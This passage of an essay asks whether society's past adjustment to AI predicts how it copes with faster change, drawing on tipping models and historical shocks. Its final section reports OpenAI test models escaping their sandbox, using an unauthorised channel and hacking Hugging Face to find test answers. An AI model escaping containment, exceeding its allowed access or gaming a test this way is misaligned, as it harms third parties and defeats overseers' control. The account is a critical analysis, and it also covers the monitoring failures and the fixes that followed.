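The two models can be combined by measuring the size of a shock as the peak lag it causes. Ten units of change in one year cause about four times the peak lag of ten units spread over ten years. Under the first prior above, a society that had survived the slower change would have about a 70% chance of surviving the faster one. If change continued at the faster rate for the full ten years, the peak lag would be ten times that of the slower change, and the chance of survival would be 50%.

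The lag model also quantifies the effect of Altman's exponential curve. If the total amount of change doubles every year and the response time is two years, the lag settles at about 58% of the total change, so it also doubles every year. A society that was two units behind would be five units behind 16 months later, which would be the limit of its tolerance unless that limit had also risen.

### Misremembering the lag

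When change is steady, society's lag behind it is proportional to the speed of change. If society was 2 units behind when change ran at one unit a year, and it can tolerate a lag of 5 units, it could cope with change up to 2.5 times as fast.

Suppose instead that people remember the upheaval as milder than it was, and think they were only 0.5 units behind rather than 2. This implies a response time of six months instead of two years, so they will calculate that society could cope with change ten times as fast, which is four times the true limit. At that speed the lag would actually climb towards 20, four times the tolerable amount. They would not notice the mistake at the old speed, because 2 and 0.5 are both well below the tolerable lag of 5.

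An error in the other direction makes people too cautious. If they remember a lag of 4, they will think society can tolerate only a 25% increase in speed.

The tolerance of 5 is only an assumption. A society that fell 2 units behind without a crisis has shown that it can tolerate 2, and any higher estimate comes from the prior. Even an accurate memory of the past proves only that society can cope with the speed of change it has already faced.

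### When speed alone causes collapse

Mathematicians and climate scientists have studied this problem under the name rate-induced tipping. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish it from two more familiar ways a system can abruptly leave its usual state. Conditions may reach a level that makes that state unstable, or random fluctuations may knock the system out of it. In rate-induced tipping, a stable state exists the whole time but moves too fast for the system to keep up.

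Their simplest model generalizes the lag model. A system moves towards a resting point that is itself moving, and it tips if it ever falls further behind than a fixed distance. They call this distance the tipping radius, and it is the same quantity as the tolerable lag. With one variable and a steady drift, the lag is rτ, so the system avoids tipping as long as rτ is less than the radius.

The next example suggests that the lag model may be too optimistic, because the pull towards the resting point weakens as the system falls behind. Measuring the pull near the resting point and applying the simple formula would give a maximum safe speed four times the true one. Institutions might behave in a similar way if falling behind uses up the staff and attention they need to catch up. A court can clear a small backlog by working late, but with an enormous one it may spend much of its time managing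 the queue. In the same example, a system already displaced towards danger tolerates less speed than one that starts at rest, so a society still catching up with one change might be less able to handle the next.

*Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) explains that some systems are endangered by how fast conditions change, not by any level those conditions reach. One example is Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose only life is two kinds of daisy, which reflect different amounts of sunlight and so together regulate the planet's temperature. *Rate-induced biosphere collapse in the Daisyworld model* (Arnscheidt and Alkhayuon, 2024) shows that a fast enough change in sunlight can kill all the daisies, even if they could live indefinitely at every level of sunlight along the way. Likewise, even if people can live well alongside AI at every level of capability, it doesn't follow that they can move safely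 from one level to another at any speed.

Ritchie et al. (2023) explain in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* that a system can sometimes pass a threshold and recover unharmed if it stays past it only briefly compared with its own natural timescale. In the worked example above, society spent 16 months beyond its tolerance, which isn't brief compared with its response time of two years. The lag model can't show whether that would be long enough to cause lasting damage.

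All these results come from systems whose equations the researchers wrote, and nobody has the equations for a society. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*, suggest that a vast range of adapting systems, including human societies, could collapse when conditions change too fast, but they say this needs further research.

### Species in a changing climate

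Evolutionary biology offers a closer parallel, because the populations it studies do adapt. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews models in which the best value of a trait, such as body size, shifts as the environment changes. At first the population barely responds, because being slightly off the best value does little harm. As it falls further behind, natural selection becomes stronger, until the population evolves as fast as the environment changes and the gap stays constant. Above a critical rate of environmental change, the gap is so large that the population can't replace itself and dies out.

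According to the review, a population may shrink after one sudden change and then recover, provided it started out large and the change was not too big. But if the environment keeps changing, a population that has fallen too far behind gets no chance to catch up. Recovery from a single event, such as the arrival of ChatGPT in schools, is therefore weaker evidence about a long acceleration than about another single event.

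Weak pressure can also be dangerous. In these models, a population under weak selection drifts further from the best trait value because little pushes it back. If chat assistants caused most institutions only mild inconvenience, those institutions may have had little reason to change.

Biologists can roughly estimate the critical rate. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species. Half went extinct within 141 generations of the environment starting to shift, and only 5.1% lasted the full 240,000. The survivors typically evolved by about 3% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much a trait varies within the population) per generation. But they had about twice the typical supply of new genetic variation.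 After correcting for this, Pagel and colleagues put the typical sustainable rate at about 2%.

The correction is a warning against learning only from survivors, because their record overstates what a typical population can do. Societies that survived past upheavals and wrote their history may be unrepresentative in the same way.

Pagel and colleagues also point out that a population can change steadily, and so seem to be keeping up, while falling further behind. About 600 of their simulated populations survived for at least 10,000 generations and then died out before the simulation ended. Visible adjustment is therefore poor evidence that the lag is small. Schools that rewrite their AI rules every term are adapting, but knowing whether they are keeping up requires comparing the rules with what students can now do.

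Researchers have tried to make that comparison for some wild animals. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* compares a population's estimated lag with a calculated critical lag, at which the population could only just replace itself. People who argue that society will adapt to AI because it absorbed past advances give no estimate of either lag for society.

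The parallel is limited because species adapt mainly by some individuals leaving more offspring than others, while people can foresee a change and prepare for it. Biology has a partial equivalent in plasticity, an organism's ability to adjust within its lifetime. Kopp and Matuszewski report that plasticity raises the critical rate, although its drawbacks can cancel some of the benefit. Human foresight presumably raises it much more, but a change could still be too fast.

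### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

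If everything sped up tenfold, including thought and conversation, history would run the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people mostly don't. They compare it to living through the last century's technological change at its normal speed while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the American drug regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice of its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine, and the meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

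In the lag model, society's lag under steady change is rτ, the rate of change times the response time. If the rate rises tenfold, the lag also grows tenfold if the response time doesn't change, but stays the same if the response time falls to a tenth. With a response time of two years, a century of change at one unit a year leaves society at most 2 units behind, while the same 100 units of change in a decade leave it 19.9 units behind.

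The forecast of a tenfold speed-up depends on how fast AI can increase research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow roughly 600-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers overall.

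One objection is that research also needs laboratories, materials and time. Adding researchers won't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress could be uneven and still add up to a century's worth, with mathematics, computing and simulation far ahead of particle physics or medicine. They also expect researchers to design much better experiments and eventually to automate them. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the case is no longer clear in a model where extra researchers soon have little to do but wait for results.

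Even if they are right about research, society has to adjust only to technology that affects it. Most inventions take years to spread, so y could grow much more slowly than the number of discoveries. A tenfold speed-up in research might produce only a threefold speed-up in the changes schools and employers face. With a tolerance of 5 and a true past lag of 2, even a threefold speed-up would be slightly too much if it lasted long enough, but that result depends entirely on these illustrative numbers.

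MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast progress would require people to make some hard-to-reverse decisions too quickly for the usual method of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Society used this method to deal with most of the trouble chat assistants caused, so the record of that period is a particularly weak guide to a time when the method no longer works. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress. They expect enormous benefits, and they think AI advisers could significantly improve decisions.

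### Where the models fail

The models above treat society as a single thing with one threshold and one response time, but a more realistic model would have many of each. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes a similar case in ecology, "partial tipping", in which a spread of critical values replaces the single threshold. Adaptation can blur the threshold too. In the simulations in *Adaptive foraging of pollinators fosters gradual tipping under resource competition*, pollinator communities that could switch between plants still collapsed under rapid change, but less abruptly than those that couldn't. A society may similarly lose some functions well before others, which would give people more warning than the threshold model suggests.

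Differences in response time matter even more. The table gives the peak lag for four institutions, each with a different response time, when ten units of change arrive slowly or quickly.

| Response time | Ten units over ten years | Ten units over one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| 10 years | 6.3 | 9.5 |

If every institution can tolerate a lag of 5, those that respond within six months cope at either speed, and those that need ten years fall too far behind even in the slow case. The speed-up changes the outcome for institutions that take a year or two to respond, which cope comfortably with the slow change but can't cope with the fast one. Someone who had watched only the slow change would have had no reason to single them out.

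The average speed at which institutions adapt can mislead, because a crisis requires only one main function to break down. A society in which most institutions adapt quickly may still be as fragile as its slowest essential one. Fast institutions also depend on slow ones. A school system can reverse a ban on ChatGPT within months, but redesigning teacher training takes years. And chat assistants didn't test all institutions equally. They put a good deal of pressure on homework but very little on, for example, the systems that detect new diseases, so the calm in the years after their release is almost no evidence of how those systems would cope if AI made pathogens easier to design.

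The models also hold capacity fixed, although exposure can raise it. People who have dealt with one wave of AI may have written procedures, trained staff and learned whom to call. If each absorbed shock raised society's capacity by a quarter, ten shocks would raise it about ninefold, and a long series of small shocks would prepare society very well for a large one. This is the best reason to think that the record of chat assistants is stronger evidence about larger changes than the threshold model implies.

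But shocks can also reduce a society's capacity to absorb later ones, by using up money, patience and experienced staff. If each shock reduced that capacity by 5%, ten would reduce it by about 40%. While the shocks stay small, a society can keep absorbing them without a crisis whether its capacity is growing or shrinking.

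## Did earlier records of smooth adjustment predict the next shock?

Long before chat assistants, economists and officials used the shocks their societies had absorbed to predict how well those societies would handle the next one. We can now check some of those predictions against what happened.

### The calm before 2008

The American economy became much steadier from the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. Bernanke (2004) reported in *The Great Moderation* that quarterly growth had become about half as variable as before, and inflation about a third as variable. He was then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and later became its chairman.

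His predecessor as chairman, Alan Greenspan, took the calm as evidence of resilience. Greenspan (2005) said in *Economic flexibility* that nothing in more than eighteen years at the Federal Reserve had surprised him more than the economy's "remarkable ability" to absorb shocks. The shocks he listed were a one-day fall of a fifth in share prices in October 1987, a credit crunch in the early 1990s, the bursting of the stock market bubble in 2000, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a steep rise in energy prices. The economy had come through them with only two recessions, the shallowest since the Second World War. He credited deregulation, information technology and new financial products such as credit default swaps, which let banks pass the risk of bad loans to insurers, pension funds and hedge funds.

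This is very close to the argument about AI. Greenspan was surprised by how little had gone wrong and attributed it to adaptability. Like Altman, he also hedged, calling the idea that the economy could now withstand most significant shocks "a proposition as yet not fully tested".

The test came within three years, when American house prices fell, borrowers defaulted, and banks stopped lending to each other because they couldn't tell which were solvent. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. A day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold protection against default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. Much of the risk that banks thought they had passed on had ended up with a firm that couldn't pay. Congress then authorised $700 billion to support the financial system, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. This was a crisis in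 the strict sense, because ordinary institutions could not restore the flow of credit in time.

The economy had already absorbed the fall in share prices after 2000, which destroyed trillions of dollars of wealth, roughly as much as the later fall in house values. The main difference was that households had borrowed heavily to buy the houses, and banks to hold the mortgages, so the losses hit the institutions that everyone else relied on for credit. The financial system had also changed since most of the earlier shocks. Greenspan himself stressed how different it was from the one of 25 years before, which makes the crash of 1987 weaker evidence about the system of 2005.

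The calm probably helped to cause the crisis, too. Two weeks before the October speech, Greenspan gave a longer version to business economists, warning that "success at stabilization carries its own risks". He said that when people see less risk, they presume that stability will last and make longer commitments, and that long periods of low concern about credit risk had always ended in a reversal. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Cites U.S.' Economic Flexibility* reported that another Federal Reserve governor, Susan Bies, warned on the day of the October speech that risky property lending could hurt the banks.

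Absorbing several shocks can change how people behave and leave them less able to absorb the next one. The same could happen with AI if companies that have had no serious accident give their systems wider access and keep fewer staff who could take over from those systems.

Bernanke was more careful than Greenspan about the inference. He considered three explanations of the calm: a more flexible economy, better policy and good luck. If it was mostly luck, he said, there was no particular reason to expect it to continue. He cited economists who had simulated the years after 1984 using the monetary policy of the 1970s and found that growth would have been nearly as steady. *Recent U.S. Macroeconomic Stability* (Ahmed, Levin and Wilson, 2004) likewise found that smaller shocks accounted for much of the change. Bernanke doubted that luck explained so much, because the Middle East was no calmer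 than before and several regions had been through financial crises in the 1990s, and he gave more of the credit to central banks. Evidence that the calm was partly luck was therefore in print four years before the crash, but nobody could have used it to predict when the luck would end.

The Great Moderation may still have been real. In *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" in Hindsight*, on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that growth and inflation could well turn out steadier on average after 1984 than in the 1960s and 1970s. If he's right, the economy had become better at absorbing ordinary shocks but was still vulnerable to an unusual one.

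### Pandemics before Covid-19

The influenza pandemic of 2009 was milder than the ones governments had planned for. Later estimates put the deaths in its first year at between about 150,000 and 575,000 worldwide, not far from the toll of ordinary seasonal flu. An official British review judged in 2010 that the country's response to that virus had been highly satisfactory. An international committee that reviewed the World Health Organization's performance also considered how the world would handle a worse virus, and concluded in 2011 that it was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic.

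In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The index warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only about 40. But on 26 February 2020 President Trump showed reporters a chart of the ranking and pointed out that the United States was number one. Coming first meant only that other countries had scored lower, so it was weak evidence that the United States could cope with an epidemic.

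More than a million Americans had died of Covid-19 by mid-2022. New Zealand, which the index had ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than usual in 2020. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, about 26 times the highest estimate of deaths in the first year of the 2009 pandemic.

Researchers disagree about whether the index predicted outcomes. A 2022 comparison of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death, but it did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and each other. A later analysis in *BMJ Global Health* adjusted for age differences and unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. Either way, the United States did much worse than its score implied.

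Covid-19 differed from the 2009 flu pandemic in kind as well as size. British planners had concentrated on influenza, and a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2009 pandemic left the United States worse equipped in one respect, because the federal government gave out a large part of its stockpile of N95 masks that year and never fully replaced them.

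Covid-19 also provided some evidence for the optimists. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, although earlier vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. Forecasters who rely on past records can also underestimate how quickly people will act.

### Chinese imports

Economists expected trade with China to cost some Americans their jobs, but they mostly thought the losses would be spread thinly. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, illustrate this reasoning with furniture factory closures in North Hickory, North Carolina. The laid-off workers would look for jobs in other industries and places, so they would end up little worse off than similarly skilled people in Houston or Miami. Greenspan made the same assumption in 2005, when he said that "Workers, of necessity, migrate with the capital."

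Between 1991 and 2015, China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% to 17.6%. The pressure on American industry levelled off around 2010, so Autor and colleagues could study the nine years that followed. They compared areas whose industries competed heavily with Chinese goods to areas whose industries did not.

Import competition reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by an estimated 1.54 percentage points, just over half of the total fall. The overall employment rate fell by 86% as much as manufacturing employment did, so other industries took on few of the displaced workers. Only immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers, and Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, noted that the expected migration to places with better jobs "broadly failed to occur".

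The United States as a whole probably gained slightly from trade with China, partly through cheaper goods. The conference draft of *On the Persistence of the China Shock* compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to that trade with one at the 25th. Over 19 years, income per person grew by about 1.8 percentage points less in the more exposed area. The ordinary gap between fast- and slow-growing areas was much larger, at about 12 points. But the losses lasted, and Autor and colleagues calculate that a substantial number of areas became poorer in absolute terms, even after allowing generously for lower prices.

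In 2016 the same economists reported in *The China shock* that job gains in other industries had yet to appear. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that the exposed places had more than replaced the jobs they lost. Employment rates there could still be low, as the earlier study found, because the number of residents had held up too. The new jobs were mostly in services and often badly paid. Autor and colleagues attribute the recovery almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. The former factory workers never fully recovered their earnings.

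On average, the people who had been working in these towns' factories in 2000 had not adjusted by 2019, although someone who counted only the jobs in the towns that year would conclude that the towns had.

In this case, the historical record was a better guide than economists' expectations, which relied on a model in which workers moved easily. Earlier studies had found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn less for the rest of their lives, and that people with less education rarely moved away after a downturn. In coal regions, employment rates were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

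The same shock had different effects in other countries. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs because they sold much more to China, and some Japanese areas gained jobs because their factories could buy cheaper Chinese components. So even an accurate record of how one country coped may be a poor guide to how another will cope.

### The Industrial Revolution

Altman cites job change after the Industrial Revolution to support his claim that people will find new things to do and "assimilate new tools quickly". The first part of the claim holds up well. Britain did not run out of work, and its main institutions survived decades of riots and protest. But the example is poor evidence that people adapt quickly.

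Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares how much British workers produced with how much their wages would buy. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the slow period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in a book published in 1845, at about the time their wages were beginning to catch up. His annual growth rates show when the gap opened:

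| Period | Output per worker | Average real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Over the 120 years from 1780, output per worker rose by about 177% and the real wage by about 150%, so somebody looking back from 1900 could fairly say that workers had received most of the benefit. But in *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, an earlier version of the work, Allen found that between 1800 and 1840 output per worker rose by 37% while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. A child who started in a mill at 15 in 1800 would have spent a 40-year career without sharing in gains that went to people born later. Averages also hide the groups who did worst, such as the handloom weavers, whose earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

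Allen thinks wage growth paused because of the way the economy grew. The new machines, railways and cities needed a great deal of capital, which raised profits. Owners reinvested part of those profits, and wages began to keep pace with output only after several decades, once enough capital had accumulated. Other historians blame accidents, such as bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive. The cause matters for forecasting. AI also needs enormous amounts of capital, so if Allen is right, it could delay wage growth in a similar way, whereas accidents need not happen again.

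Economic historians also dispute the figures. Gregory Clark argues that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that wage growth also pauses in Clark's series, and that Clark's output estimate relies on rents from new leases, which rose faster than average rents during wartime inflation.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that the purchasing power of earnings grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because the prices of what workers bought rose relative to the prices of what they made. A cotton worker's wage could keep up with the value of the cloth and still buy no more bread. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of technology seriously reducing labour's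 share "must look elsewhere". This is a strong objection to Allen's account of how income was divided, but workers' purchasing power still lagged behind their output.

The data also can't show hardship very well if it lasted only a few years. Estimates of output exist for only a handful of years before 1860, and Allen interpolated the rest, which he says leaves the series artificially smooth.

*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) divides the last four centuries in Britain and the United States into four phases. Output per worker grew in all of them, but the average real wage was flat in two, from 1770 to 1840 and again since the 1970s. So although technology has made workers much richer over the centuries, it may not do so within their own working lives.

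### Adjustments that went better

The automation of telephone exchanges is one of the best-documented cases of society adjusting to the loss of a large occupation. In 1920, telephone operators connected most calls by hand and made up about 2% of working women in the United States, and 4% of those who were young, white and American-born. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began to replace them with mechanical switches and dial telephones. The final changeover at an exchange took only a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the changeover in each city, and census records to find out what happened to the women.

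The number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% after the switch. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 at the time of the switch were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than similar operators in cities that hadn't switched. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, those from cities that had switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paid occupation. In one survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators had found other work after a year, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

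Women who came of age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to be working as earlier cohorts had been, because new jobs for secretaries, typists and restaurant workers replaced the lost ones. Much of the growth in office work was in industries that had not employed office workers before, which suggests that employers found new uses for people who would otherwise have become operators. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear fall in wages, although their data could not rule out a 10% change in either direction.

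When young women lost one of their most common first jobs, they found others, and the fear that the next generation would have nothing to do was largely mistaken. This is good evidence for optimism about young people who can't get into the occupations most exposed to AI.

How well the result applies to AI depends on how many jobs AI affects at once. Women who would have become operators could take office jobs instead because most office work was still growing. As Mowshowitz objected, changing jobs doesn't help if AI is better at the new work too. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone automation directly affected a relatively small share of all jobs. They also found that in cities where the Great Depression was most severe, employment among young women did fall after the switch.

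Each city switched to dial suddenly, but the national change was slow. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the conversion was not complete until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the company took nearly a century to automate work that a machine invented in the 1880s could do. Turnover among operators was as high as 40% a year, so companies could presumably shrink the workforce considerably just by hiring fewer replacements. Feigenbaum and Gross expect most modern automation to arrive more slowly than a single city's switch to dial, which would give young people time to choose other careers, but a rapid AI takeoff would take away that time.

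A few large adjustments have been fast as well. At the end of the Second World War, the American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to under 2 million in two years, and the government cancelled most of its weapons orders. Several prominent economists had predicted mass unemployment, but the rate stayed around 4%. Families had savings from the war and wanted cars and houses, the government paid for veterans to study, and many women left their wartime jobs, not always willingly. It also helped that employers and workers already knew how to run a peacetime economy, an advantage they would not have in a change to something new. Still, this case is evidence against assuming that a society can't move a tenth of its workforce within two years.

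### Why a list of cases can't give a failure rate

Critics of the argument from past absorption can cite the financial crisis, Covid-19 and the towns that lost their factories, while defenders can cite telephone operators, demobilisation and the Year 2000 problem. Neither list shows how likely society is to absorb the next large shock, because both sides chose their cases knowing how they ended.

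Suppose there had been 200 large shocks in modern history, and 20 of them had led to crises. The true failure rate would be 10%. Someone who collected five famous disasters would find a rate of 100%, and someone who collected five successes would find 0%. Combining the lists for balance would still give the wrong rate, 50%, because they contain equal numbers of disasters and successes.

Statements of confidence raise the same difficulty. To know whether they predict trouble, a researcher would need to count the ones followed by calm years as well as the ones followed by crises. Remarks praising the economy's resilience shortly before 2008 are easy to find and now look like a warning sign, but anyone who had said the same thing every year from 1988 would have been right about the following year almost every time.

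A better method would choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they ended, such as including every technology that threatened at least 1% of a country's jobs within 20 years. Feigenbaum and Gross do something similar on a smaller scale by including almost 3,000 cities, with and without dial telephones, regardless of what happened to the workers. Autor and colleagues likewise compare areas across the whole country. Both studies reliably show who gained and lost from one shock, but neither can be used to estimate how often shocks in general end badly.

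Even with a complete list, we would have to decide what counts as success, as we do with the record of chat assistants. The China shock, telephone automation and Britain before 1840 all count as successes if the national economy only had to keep working, but as failures if the workers who lost out had to recover. The choice of test could easily change the failure rate more than adding another dozen examples would.

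Hand-picked cases still have narrower uses. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that society can adapt to anything, or the claim that it can't adapt to fast change. Past cases also suggest checking whether years without a serious AI accident have led people to drop their safeguards, and whether workers who lose their jobs to AI have other growing occupations to move into.

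## What happened where AI capability jumped within months?

In 2026, AI capability jumped within months in at least two fields. Models became much better at breaking into software, and they began proving mathematical conjectures that people had worked on for decades. Both cases test whether the way society absorbed past advances still predicts how it will adapt when change comes faster than it did with chat assistants. Because both are recent, dated records cover most of what happened.

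### A model held back

To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Defenders have to write a patch that removes the flaw and get people to install it.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at both parts of an attack that the company decided not to release it publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to the model so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar one.

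Some critics suspected hype. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* it called the model a step up from earlier ones. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of skill at developing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. That is a large jump for defenders to deal with, but much smaller than a rapid takeoff, in which years of progress would arrive in months.

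The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Newly recorded severe flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

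### The repair queue

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Large software makers coped fairly well. According to Anthropic's first progress report, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into its latest release.

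Open-source software was harder, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by 22 May:

| Stage | Severe flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The reported flaws include some that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them.)

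Maintainers had patched only 14% of the severe flaws that Anthropic had reported. The figure is low partly because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and Anthropic probably missed some patches that were released without an announcement. But Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

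Anthropic says a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only the flaws maintainers have already patched, it is too low, because it leaves out the slow ones still waiting for a patch.

This queue is a measurable lag in adaptation. AI had made flaws easy to find, but people still needed time to check, report and repair them. The flaws were already in the software, so finding them did no harm by itself. The danger comes when attackers can search as easily as defenders before people have written and installed the patches.

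Holding the model back gave defenders a short head start. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Project Glasswing had launched nine weeks before this release. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a reported flaw, so even one that Anthropic had reported on the first day could still have been unfixed.

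No general breakdown followed. But Anthropic and Epoch AI count flaws and patches, not successful attacks or the resulting losses, so their figures can't show whether smaller-scale damage increased. Of the four explanations for an avoided crisis, preparation is a strong candidate here, because defenders did repair serious flaws. The hazard may also have been weaker than Anthropic feared. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

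### The attack on Hugging Face

In July the attackers were AI models. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software and had deliberately reduced their safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Without being told to, the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

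The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet and an unauthorised message channel |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident; it later rebuilds the affected system, and testing resumes |
| 11 July | The models run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
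| 12 July | They gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity, and the company begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The models spread through Hugging Face's systems in about a day, and OpenAI took another week to notice. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies' teams were in contact.

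Missing technology explains little of OpenAI's delay. The company already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen a warning sign in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was. Although OpenAI knew more about these models than anyone else, it took nearly eight weeks to act on the first sign of trouble.

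The models did limited damage. They obtained some private data and used four accounts on four other services, but they did not reach OpenAI's customer data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials.

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and required monitoring whenever its most capable models used tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it told staff to halt the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

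The attack also showed a drawback of restricting powerful models, which protects the organisations given access but may leave others worse equipped when an attack comes. Hugging Face responded with a Chinese model running on its own machines, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported, and OpenAI added the company to its programme for trusted defenders only afterwards. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

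The dates make OpenAI's eventual shutdown of the models poor evidence that its safeguards worked. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

### A threshold set in advance

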